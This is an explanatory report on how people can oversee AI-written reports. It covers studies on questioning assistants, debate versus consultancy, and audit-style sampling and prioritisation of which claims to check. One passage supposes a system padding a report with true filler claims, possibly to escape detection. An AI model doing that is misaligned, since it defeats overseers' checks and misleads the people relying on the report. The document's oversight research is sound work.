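Harder questions could explain why participants who asked the assistant more on MMLU were less accurate, even if asking did no harm. People tend to ask more when they don't know the answer, which is also when they are more often wrong. Recchia and colleagues similarly suggest that participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Participants were most accurate when they asked nothing. This would also explain the result on QuALITY, where nobody knew the answer beforehand because they hadn't read the story.

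Differences in difficulty alone explain the QuALITY result less well. Some of the story questions must have been harder than others, yet people did not send more messages before wrong answers than before right ones, though the time limit may have prevented this. An experiment that randomly assigned how many questions people ask the model would be needed to settle the matter. If people and the model did well together mainly because they knew different things, the benefit will shrink as models come to know more.

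Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on subjects they would know little about. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban, with two possible answers per question. Participants were right 55% of the time before they consulted GPT-3.5, and the model was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Half of the participants only questioned the model, and were then right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone. The other half also saw the model's arguments for both answers, and were right 73% of the time.

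The extended version reports 192 cases, one per participant, in which the model's direct answer was wrong. Participants answered 72 of these questions correctly. In 20 of the 72, the model supported the right answer when questioned. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Skilled questioning thus corrected about 21% of the model's errors (40 of 192), while tossing a coin would have corrected half.

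Participants' overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also ended up wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions the model had answered correctly. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted every answer. Seeing arguments for both sides did make participants more accurate where the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. They also warn that looking for contradictions will not work on a model that is consistently wrong.

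### Research that only confirms

The participants in that experiment had no outside sources. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 questions of the same kinds, with surgery in place of general medicine. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral, for example, the first research question was about the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

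The suggested questions did not improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not and 75% for GPT-4's own answers. The first 67 participants did slightly but significantly worse with the suggestions than without. The remaining 39, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer under revised instructions, did about equally well either way. A separate group of ten people who never saw an AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 main participants.

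Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Many participants treated a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One who had settled on a wrong answer wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

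Some of these people were unlucky, since a sensible search can miss the decisive source. But people who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in wrong answers, and these participants became more confident. One explanation is that they gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model. Another is that the easily found sources on the questions GPT-4 got wrong would mislead anyone.

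Many of the suggestions were also poor. Experts reviewed those for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Following a poor suggestion uses up research time and may turn up something that agrees with the model on a minor point, which people then count in its favour.

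An overseer can guard against this by deciding, before searching, what would show the claim to be false. For the claim about the Amazon investigation, that would be an official timetable with a different date. If the search finds neither the claimed date nor another one, the overseer has learned very little. The experiment's participants were lay people working on hard questions in unfamiliar fields, so experts checking work in their own field may be less prone to the bias.

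### What the assistant should show

If an assistant's verdict can mislead people, it may be better for the assistant to supply evidence without a verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker that searched the web and rated 1,918 sentences from Gemini models' answers as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers first used repeated questioning to decide which sentences people should look at. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with it.

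The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%. Leaving those sentences, about 15% of the total, to people and accepting the fact-checker's verdict on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

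They then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output for the low-confidence sentences. Only search results with quoted passages, shown without reasoning or a verdict, significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, people with this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without help. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

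Adding the AI system's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the system had judged correctly. On the sentences it had judged wrongly, people did significantly worse than those without help, so there was no overall gain. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, though showing the verdict alone did not do so significantly. Two opposing reports, one for and one against the sentence's accuracy, caused no over-reliance but did not help either. Similarly, participants in the study by Irons and colleagues caught more errors with retrieved paragraphs than with an AI explanation.

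When several people with the quoted evidence voted on each low-confidence sentence, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. After the same pool of people had more practice, their accuracy without help on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer improved their judgments. Help that included reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made their judgments less accurate. An assistant may therefore help new overseers but make experienced ones less accurate.

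Dividing the work by confidence may also help less on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested it with more than 420 participants and found that it gained only 0.4 percentage points over AI alone. People were right and the AI system wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained no more than 8.9 points.

### Two debaters or one adviser

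The experiments on debate compare it with consultancy, where a judge questions a single adviser who argues for one answer. In most of them, the researchers assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters and advisers had read but the judges had not. The debaters and advisers could show the judge short, verified quotations. In both settings, judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

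Each further round of questioning also lowered a judge's score by 0.05 bits. For comparison, a judge who started at 50% and became certain of the right answer gained one bit.

| Who argued | Judges correct | Average rounds | Information gained per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits |
| One person | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits |
| GPT-4 against itself | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits |
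| GPT-4 alone | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits |

Only debates between people gave judges more information than the 0.05 bits the score deducted for each round. In the other settings, judges would have scored better on average by staying at 50% and stopping at once. They were right most of the time, but the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. The researchers chose the size of the deduction, so these results do not show that questioning a single adviser is never worthwhile. But a round of debate between people gave judges about nine times as much information as a round with one human adviser.

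When a judge's only adviser was a person arguing for a wrong answer, the judge was fooled 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with human advisers, the adviser was dishonest and the judge failed to get the key evidence out of them. With GPT-4 as the adviser, the pattern was reversed, and judges answered correctly more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), probably because it lied badly. Michael and colleagues expected that to change as models became more persuasive.

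Debate judges often stopped too soon. They made 25% of their mistakes after a single round, and another 8% by ending the debate as soon as they had changed their minds. Waiting one more round would have given the other side a chance to reply. An overseer who has just changed their mind because of an assistant's answer could ask for the best objection to that answer before deciding.

Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). According to a review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without one. Letting judges comment between rounds made little difference to their accuracy, either in debates or with a single adviser. In debates, one likely reason is that the opposing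 debater has read the story and already knows which weak points to raise. In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

More recent experiments with human judges have replaced stories the judges hadn't read with factual topics on which people may start out with a false belief. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and found that judges' accuracy improved by 6.9% after a debate but worsened by 1.3% after consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten little-known scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 making the arguments. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, where the judge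 questioned one adviser, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The debate group started lower and so had more room to improve, which weakens the comparison. The groups finished nine points apart, and with roughly 100 people in each, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. An accuracy of 57.6% is also not much better than guessing between two answers. Judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate did better, with 74% accuracy. Accuracy did not improve when groups of judges discussed the debate afterwards, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

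Debate seems to help most when the debaters can show the judge decisive evidence that the judge lacks. In the experiments by Khan et al. and Michael et al., the debaters could quote from the story, whereas in those by Carro et al., the debaters had no special access to the facts. Overseers should ask opposing assistants for passages they can look up, as well as arguments.

Another reason for caution is that real assistants do not argue for the wrong answer half the time. Forcing an adviser to do so makes consultancy look worse, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) removes this handicap from its own comparison. Recchia and colleagues knew of no experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model free to choose which answer to defend.

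### When a question is worth a check

In the example of the 40-claim report, the overseer has 40 minutes left after reading, enough for six checks and two questions or for five checks and five questions. Three extra questions therefore take as long as one check. Five checks will find more errors than six only if the extra questions make each check over 20% more likely to expose an error (6 ÷ 5 = 1.2). If 5% of the claims chosen without those questions are wrong, the questions must raise that share above 6%. Even moderately informative answers could do that. But an overseer with time for only two checks should be more reluctant to give one up, because the remaining check would have to be twice as likely to find an error.

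None of the experiments measured how much questioning the assistant improves the choice of claims to check. Questions are most likely to improve it when they produce conflicting answers, either from two assistants or from repeated runs of one, as with the low-confidence sentences that Jain and colleagues passed to people.

Questions can also save time by making checks shorter. If asking the assistant for the exact page and passage behind a claim takes two minutes and cuts the check from six minutes to three, the overseer saves a minute. The saving disappears if the passage could mislead out of context, because the overseer then has to read the surrounding text. When a single claim decides the matter and its source is already at hand, opening the source is better than asking about it.

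## How many claims must be checked, and what does a clean result show?

An overseer who has read the 40-claim report and has time to check six claims may well find nothing wrong, even though two of the 40 are false. How likely this is depends on how the overseer picks the claims. Picking at random is seldom the best way to find errors, but it is a useful baseline because its chance of finding one is easy to calculate.

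### The chance of missing every error

Suppose a report contains *n* claims, *f* of them false, and the overseer checks *b* at random. Write C(*n*, *b*) for the number of different sets of *b* claims that the overseer could pick. Only C(*n* − *f*, *b*) of those sets consist entirely of true claims. If every check gives the right answer, the probability of a clean result, in which no checked claim turns out to be false, is therefore

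C(*n* − *f*, *b*) ÷ C(*n*, *b*).

If two of the report's 40 claims are false, the chance that ten randomly chosen checks miss both is C(38, 10) ÷ C(40, 10), or about 56%. Ten checks leave 30 claims unchecked, so the chance that the first false claim is among them is 30/40. If it is, the chance that the second is too is 29/39. Multiplying the two also gives about 56%.

| Random checks of 40 claims | Minutes needed | Chance of missing both false claims | Chance of finding both |
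|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 72% | 2% |
| 10 | 60 | 56% | 6% |
| 20 | 120 | 24% | 24% |
| 31 | 186 | 5% | 60% |

Ten checks would take the whole hour and leave no time for reading. An overseer would need 31 checks, or just over three hours, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, and even then there is a 40% chance that a false claim remains.

In practice the overseer does not know how many claims are false and has to infer it from the result. If ten of the 40 claims were false, ten checks would all come out clean only 3.5% of the time. If nine were false, this would happen 5.2% of the time. Ten clean checks therefore rule out ten or more false claims with 95% confidence, but not nine.

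### Error rates and single documents

Someone who oversees a stream of work often wants to know how frequently the system is wrong, rather than whether one report contains an error. When there are many thousands of claims, removing one hardly changes the mix, so the probability of a clean result is close to (1 − *p*)^*b*, where *p* is the share of claims that are false. For 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the overseer needs enough checks to bring this probability down to 5%:

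*b* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

This gives 59 clean checks for a rate below 5%, 299 for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. Dividing three by the rate gives nearly the same numbers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide *Audit Sampling* (1992) also gives 59 for a 5% rate, and the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, uses 60 as an example. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also reaches 299, for tests that try to make an AI model produce harmful output.

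The 95% means that if 5% or more of the claims were false, the overseer would get 59 clean checks in a row at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that fewer than 5% are false, because that probability also depends on what the overseer had reason to believe beforehand. If one of the checked claims turns out to be false, 59 checks are no longer enough. In the AICPA's tables, a plan that allows one error needs 93 checks, and a plan that allows two needs 124.

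Population size hardly affects these numbers unless the population is small. But it matters a great deal to an overseer who wants to find a few errors in one document. The table shows how many random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim.

| Claims in total | Checks needed if 5% are false | Checks needed if two are false |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 | 31 |
| 100 | 45 | 78 |
| 400 | 55 | 311 |
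| 10,000 | 59 | 7,764 |

If 5% of the claims are false, each check has about the same chance of finding a false one however many claims there are. But if only two are false, that chance falls as the number of claims grows, and the overseer has to check about 78% of them, whatever the total. With just one false claim, the fraction rises to 95%.

An overseer can learn about a system by checking six claims in each of ten reports, but 60 clean checks reveal little about any one of those reports. At an error rate just under 5%, a report of 40 claims would still contain nearly two false ones on average.

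A clean result is also much better evidence about common errors than about rare ones. Kaur considers 520 trials with no harmful output and compares two possible rates of harm, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower one. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Even a single harmful output would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1%, because a 1% rate would produce about five.

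The checked claims must also resemble the ones the overseer will rely on. Sixty clean checks on reports about large American companies may not apply to reports about small Asian ones, or to reports the same system writes after an update. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes that every piece of evidence about an AI system should have an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration it came from. A change to the system would then invalidate the evidence that depends on the changed part. Nobody has tested whether this leads to better decisions.

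### The predictive value of a pass

In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) examine how far an overseer should trust a whole report that has passed a partial check. They call a report reliable if it contains no false or unsupported claims, and define the predictive value of a pass as the probability that a report that passes the check is reliable.

Let *p* now stand for the probability, before any checks, that the report is reliable, and *q* for the probability that an unreliable report passes. A reliable report always passes if the checks are correct. Of all reports, a share *p* are therefore reliable and pass, while a share (1 − *p*) × *q* are unreliable and pass. The predictive value is the reliable part of everything that passes:

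*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *q*).

Bańka and Chudziak simulated reports by combining claims from FEVEROUS, a dataset that records whether evidence supports each claim. Half of the reports were reliable and half contained two false or unsupported claims. Each report had to pass checks on five randomly chosen claims. Out of 1,000 ten-claim reports, all 500 reliable ones would pass, along with about 110 unreliable ones, so the predictive value (the share of passing reports that are reliable) is 500 ÷ 610, or 0.820. With 80 claims per report, about 440 unreliable ones would pass, and the value falls to 500 ÷ 940, or 0.532. Five clean checks on the longer report therefore barely raise the probability that it is reliable, which was 0.5 before any checks.

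The formula also gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen predictive value, again assuming two false claims and even odds beforehand.

| Claims in the report | Value after five clean checks | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

The required predictive value depends on the stakes. If accepting an unreliable report causes a loss of *L* and accepting a reliable one brings a gain of *V*, Bańka and Chudziak show that acceptance is worthwhile only when the predictive value is at least *L* ÷ (*V* + *L*). A loss four times as large as the gain gives a threshold of 0.8. For the 40-claim report, meeting that threshold would take 20 checks and two hours' work.

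The simulations closely matched the formula, which was inevitable because they selected claims at random and assumed perfect checks. They confirm the arithmetic but are not evidence about real AI-written reports. The formula also treats all claims as equally important, and it doesn't apply when an overseer picks the most suspicious claims, which may give a much better chance of finding an error than random selection.

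Padding matters less if the added claims are as likely to be false as the original ones. When Bańka and Chudziak kept 20% of the claims in unreliable reports false at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 at ten claims to 0.761 at 80. It falls steeply when a report gains true claims and no false ones. A system could cause this by adding easy background facts, whether or not it did so to escape detection.

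Even odds are also an optimistic starting point for a long report. An 80-claim report has a 50% chance of being entirely true only if each claim has less than a 1% chance of being false, assuming that errors are independent. At a 5% chance per claim, a 40-claim report would be entirely true only 13% of the time. Ten clean checks would raise that to 21% because ten fewer claims could be wrong, but the overseer would learn nothing about the other 30. A clean result is evidence about the unchecked claims only if the error rate was uncertain to begin with or the errors have a common cause, such as a bad source.

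### Errors that matter more than others

An investment report can still be usable if it gets a founding date wrong, but perhaps not if it gets a valuation wrong. Auditors set a tolerable misstatement, which is the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong, after allowing for errors elsewhere. An overseer can similarly decide in advance how much error a report can contain and still be fit for use. If no error is acceptable, sampling cannot provide enough assurance, and the overseer has to check everything.

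Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors should individually examine any item where they cannot justify accepting sampling risk, and sample from the rest. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed six large firms in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015), and all six required or encouraged auditors to test every item larger than the tolerable misstatement. The equivalent items in an AI-written report would be the few claims that could each overturn the conclusion if wrong.

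For the remaining items, auditors often make the chance of selection proportional to value. Each dollar in an account has the same chance of being chosen, and the AICPA explains that choosing a dollar selects the whole transaction containing it. A $10,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. The auditor usually lists the items with a running total, picks a random starting point, and then selects the item reached at each fixed dollar interval.

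An overseer could use points instead of dollars. Suppose the 40-claim report has one headline claim worth 30 points, nine supporting claims worth 10 each and 30 minor claims worth 2 each, for a total of 180. With six checks, the interval is 30 points. The headline claim is then certain to be checked, each supporting claim has a one-in-three chance and each minor claim a one-in-fifteen chance. On average, the overseer would check the headline claim, three supporting claims and two minor ones.

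A clean result now puts an upper limit on the share of points attached to false claims, instead of the share of claims that are false. The benefit depends on the points being assigned correctly. A claim that seems minor may support the headline figure, and anything missing from the report has no points, so the method never selects it. Auditors have the same difficulty with items recorded at zero, which the AICPA says they must test separately.

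### When the checks themselves fail

All the formulas so far deal with sampling risk, the chance that the checked claims don't represent the unchecked ones. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong, such as choosing a test that cannot reveal the error or examining a false claim without noticing that it is false. Checking more claims reduces only sampling risk. The AICPA warns that no sampling method measures nonsampling risk, but it considers good planning and supervision enough to make that risk negligible.

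That assumption is doubtful for checks on AI work. An AI checker described in *To Err Is Human* (2025) caught 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted in scientific papers. Human specialists in the *DeepFact* study judged only 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly, and four out of five of those claims were unsupported. Huang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, but it implies that the specialists caught between 51% of the unsupported claims (if they recognised every supported claim) and 76% (if they recognised no supported claims).

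If each check has a detection rate of *d*, it finds an error with probability *p* × *d* instead of *p*, and the probability of a clean result becomes (1 − *pd*)^*b*. The 59 checks needed for a 5% error rate rise to 74 if the detection rate is 80%, and to 99 if it is 60%. At the range of detection rates implied for the specialists, between 78 and 116 checks are needed.

Suppose a report contains 40 claims, two of them false, and an overseer checks all 40 with an 80% chance of detecting each false one. Sampling risk is zero, but the chance of catching both false claims is only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so there is a 36% chance that at least one gets through.

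The calculation also assumes that the 80% detection rate holds for the errors this system makes. An overseer who checks claims by opening the cited source may catch nearly all misquotations but miss every case where the source is out of date. If most of the system's errors come from outdated sources, the detection rate is close to zero, and no number of clean checks will reveal the problem.

Sampling alone cannot measure nonsampling risk, but an overseer can estimate part of it by having better-qualified people recheck some of the claims that passed. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports such a check on AI-generated answers about heart disease. An automatic verifier had accepted 14,274 claims. Experts reviewed 100 of them without knowing the verdicts and found five wrong. The estimated error rate for all the accepted claims,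 adjusted for how the 100 were chosen, was 3.2%, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. The five errors were small departures from the guidelines, such as a threshold of 175 heartbeats a minute where the guideline gave 170.

False alarms, by contrast, can make accurate work look faulty. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of true claims, a set of 59 true claims has only a 30% chance of coming out clean. The overseer should therefore recheck each flagged claim before rejecting the work. Rechecking will not always settle whether a claim is true. In *NewsBench* (2026), a study of AI news reporting, experts judging whether claims were true reached an agreement score of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Fact-checkers also reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right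 or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. An overseer should decide what counts as false before starting, since it is otherwise tempting to excuse a doubtful claim to keep the result clean.

### Stopping early

An overseer who will accept only a clean result can stop at the first error. If 5% of the claims are false, this takes about 19 checks on average instead of 59, and if 20% are false, about five. Stopping early saves checks only when an error turns up, since a clean result still takes all 59.

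In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) developed a more general method that can also accept work early. The overseer chooses two error rates to tell apart, such as an acceptable 1% and an unacceptable 5%, and tracks how many times as likely the results so far are under the 5% rate as under the 1% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each true claim multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, and each false claim multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 5.

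The overseer accepts the work when the ratio falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19, which keeps the chance of a wrong decision at about 5% in either direction. Acceptance takes 72 checks if all are clean, or 112 if one claim is false. If two of the first eight claims checked are false, the overseer rejects the work. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error risks needs fewer checks on average when the true rate is one of the two chosen rates. A particular run can still be long, especially if the true rate lies between the two.

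Auditors use a simpler version, which the AICPA calls stop-or-go sampling. In one plan, for a tolerable error rate of 5% and a 10% risk of wrongly accepting, the auditor examines 50 items and accepts if all are clean. Otherwise the auditor continues in groups of 51, accepting if there is at most one error in the first 101 items, two in 152 or three in 203. The auditor stops at the fourth error. When the true error rate is 0.5%, this plan takes 65 items on average, compared with 77 under a fixed plan.

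The overseer has to choose the stopping rule before checking begins. Suppose an overseer plans 59 checks, finds one error and then extends to 93, the right number for a plan that allowed one error from the start. A system that is wrong 5% of the time can now pass at either 59 or 93 checks, so its probability of passing rises from 4.8% to 7.5%. In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, two of the six firms allowed auditors to double the sample after finding a deviation and accept the result if they found no more. Another said it usually did not extend the sample, because auditors would probably find more deviations.

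Newer methods let an auditor look at the results after every item. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) combines selection in proportion to value with error bounds that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. Predictions from an AI system can guide the selection, and the method gives them little weight if they prove uninformative.

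### Credit for other work

The overseer who checks claims has usually also read the report and asked questions about it. Auditors take such other work into account with the audit risk model, which the PCAOB writes as

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

Audit risk (AR) is the chance that an intolerable misstatement exists and goes undetected. Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that it arises, and control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's own controls miss it. AP is the chance that analytical procedures and other relevant tests also miss it, and TD is the chance that the sample then misses it. Auditors decide how much audit risk they can accept, estimate the other factors and solve for TD, which determines the sample size.

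For an AI-written report, the controls might be an automatic citation checker, and reading and questioning would replace the analytical procedures. The table assumes an acceptable overall risk of 5% and a tolerable error rate of 5%, and it gives no credit for low inherent risk or good controls.

| Chance that reading and questioning miss the problem | Risk allowed for the sample | Clean checks needed |
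|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 |
| 50% | 10% | 45 |
| 30% | 17% | 35 |
| 10% | 50% | 14 |

If reading and questioning halve the risk of a miss, the number of checks needed falls from 59 to 45. Each further halving saves another 13 or 14 checks, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the allowed risk. At six minutes a check, the first halving saves 84 minutes, so reading and questioning are worthwhile here if they halve the risk in less time than that.

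Christensen and colleagues found that firms make heavy use of this trade-off. One firm accepted a confidence level of only 30% from its sample when inherent and control risk were low and the analytical procedures were effective, but required 95% when there were significant risks and the other safeguards were weak. At a tolerable rate of 5%, those levels require seven and 59 clean checks respectively. An overseer who checked only seven claims would be relying almost entirely on estimates of how well everything else had worked, and the PCAOB's standard leaves those estimates to the auditor's judgment.

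### When procedures miss the same errors

Multiplying the risks is correct if the procedures fail independently. The PCAOB's standard calls the risks independent, but it defines AP and TD as the chance of missing a misstatement that the earlier checks have already missed. With those definitions, multiplying is correct even when the procedures are related. However, people may instead multiply estimates of how often each procedure fails in general, which can give the wrong result when the procedures are related.

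In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Dusenbury, Reimers and Wheeler illustrate how control risk can depend on inherent risk, using two firms with identical controls. One firm's business is inherently riskier and produces more material misstatements, so its controls are more likely to miss one. An auditor who looked only at the controls would wrongly give both firms the same control risk. Experienced auditors seem to allow for this link. When Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, asked 124 senior auditors and managers to assess eight cases, the participants' estimates of the two risks tended to rise and fall together.

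Ignoring a link between two procedures can cause a large error in the estimated miss rate. If they miss a problem with probabilities *x* and *y*, the chance that both miss it lies between *x* + *y* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *x* and *y*. Srivastava applies these bounds to the safeguards around an AI system. If reading and questioning miss the problem 50% of the time and the sample misses it 10% of the time, the model multiplies the two rates to get an overall miss rate of 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

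When claims are selected at random, a claim's chance of being checked doesn't depend on whether the reader overlooked an error in it. But a subtle error can still deceive both the reader and the checker. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle. Reading catches all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, while a check catches all the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. The check detects 80% of all errors, but only 60% of those that remain after reading. For a remaining error rate of 5%, the overseer would therefore need 99 clean checks, rather than the 74 implied by the 80% detection rate.

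AI reviewers share many of their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The effective number of independent judges is *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), where *k* is the actual number and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 therefore count as about 2.2 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the effective size of a panel of ten at 3.5, and finds that using different model families or prompt styles does not eliminate the shared errors.

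A second AI reviewer can still help. In the heart disease study, a second AI judge had rejected three of the five wrong claims that the verifier accepted, and marked another as impossible to verify. But an overseer who asks one assistant about a report and has another check the report's claims should not multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss an error.

The audit risk model requires the rate at which checking misses errors that have already survived a reading. Planted errors can supply this figure. A colleague puts known errors into a report, the overseer reads it, and the colleague notes which errors the overseer overlooks. Someone who doesn't know which claims are false then checks the overlooked errors, mixed in with true claims. The miss rate is the share of those errors that the checker also fails to catch.

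## Which claims should be checked first?

An overseer who is looking for errors can usually do better than checking at random, because claims differ in how likely they are to be false, how much harm they would do and how long they take to check. The simplest ranking combines these with the detection rate:

(chance that the claim is false × harm if it is × detection rate) ÷ minutes the check takes.

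The result is the expected harm avoided per minute of checking, assuming the overseer corrects any error the check exposes. The table applies the formula, with invented figures, to four claims from an investment report.

| Claim | Chance it is false | Harm if false | Detection rate | Minutes | Harm avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing date of an investigation | 10% | $10,000 | 95% | 2 | $475 |
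| The company's total debt | 3% | $40,000 | 90% | 3 | $360 |
| The company's valuation | 4% | $100,000 | 60% | 12 | $200 |
| Customers' opinion of the brand | 50% | $5,000 | 20% | 10 | $50 |

The date comes first, even though an error in it would do a tenth as much harm as an error in the valuation. The claim about customers is the most likely to be false but comes last, because an error would do little harm and a check would probably not reveal it.

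The inputs are guesses and do not need to be precise. The date scores more than nine times as high as the claim about customers, so it would still rank higher even if the overseer had overestimated the date's chance of being false fivefold. The date and the debt figure have such similar scores that it hardly matters which one the overseer checks first.

Going down the list in order can be a mistake when time is nearly up. With 12 minutes left, an overseer following the list would check the date and the debt figure, which would avoid an expected $2,030 of harm but leave too little time for either of the other checks. Spending all 12 minutes on the valuation would avoid an expected $2,400. An overseer who has time for only a few checks should compare combinations of checks.

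### When claims depend on each other

The table treats the claims as separate, but a valuation usually depends on the debt figure. Suppose a wrong debt figure always makes the valuation wrong, and this accounts for three percentage points of the valuation's 4% chance of being false. An error in the debt figure would then cost $140,000, and checking it would avoid $1,260 of harm per minute, far more than checking the date would. Once the debt figure passes its check, the valuation's chance of being false drops to about 1.3%, and the benefit of checking the valuation drops from $200 a minute to $65.

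Claims can also share a source. Suppose that five claims come from one database, which has a 10% chance of being out of date, and that all five are false if it is. Each error would cost $2,000, and a check takes six minutes and detects a false claim 90% of the time. Considered separately, each claim is worth only $30 a minute to check, so the overseer might check none of them. But checking any one of the five could expose the problem with all of them, so the first check is worth $150 a minute. If it finds no error, a second is worth about $16 a minute. The overseer should therefore update the ranking after every result.

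### Why the least certain claim may not come first

An overseer can ask an assistant how confident it is in each claim and check the least certain ones first. This copies a method from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a model helps to choose the examples that people label for its training. The method, called uncertainty sampling, is common and picks the examples the model is least sure about. Jain and colleagues used a similar method to find the sentences on which people were more accurate than an AI fact-checker.

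Uncertainty is only worth resolving if the answer could change a decision. The value of information is how much learning something first is expected to improve the decision. Suppose an investor would gain $10,000 by acting on a claim if it is true and lose $40,000 if it is false. Acting without a check is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 80% likely to be true. The table shows how much the investor should be willing to pay for a check that is always right.

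| Chance the claim is true | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0 (does not act) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $0 (either choice) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 95% | $7,500 (acts) | $9,500 | $2,000 |

The check is worth most when the claim is 80% likely to be true, because the investor's two options are then equally good, even though uncertainty is greatest at 50%. At 95%, the check's value equals the 5% chance that the claim is false times the $40,000 loss. The simple ranking gives the same answer there because it assumes that the overseer will rely on a claim unless a check refutes it. A check is worth nothing if no result would change the decision, such as when the overseer has already found enough errors to reject the report.

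Uncertainty sampling also misses errors that the model makes confidently. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to test AI models with fewer labels, compared an image classifier's uncertainty with its actual errors. For some images, the uncertainty understated the error by orders of magnitude. The combined predictions of several separately trained models revealed most of these confident mistakes.

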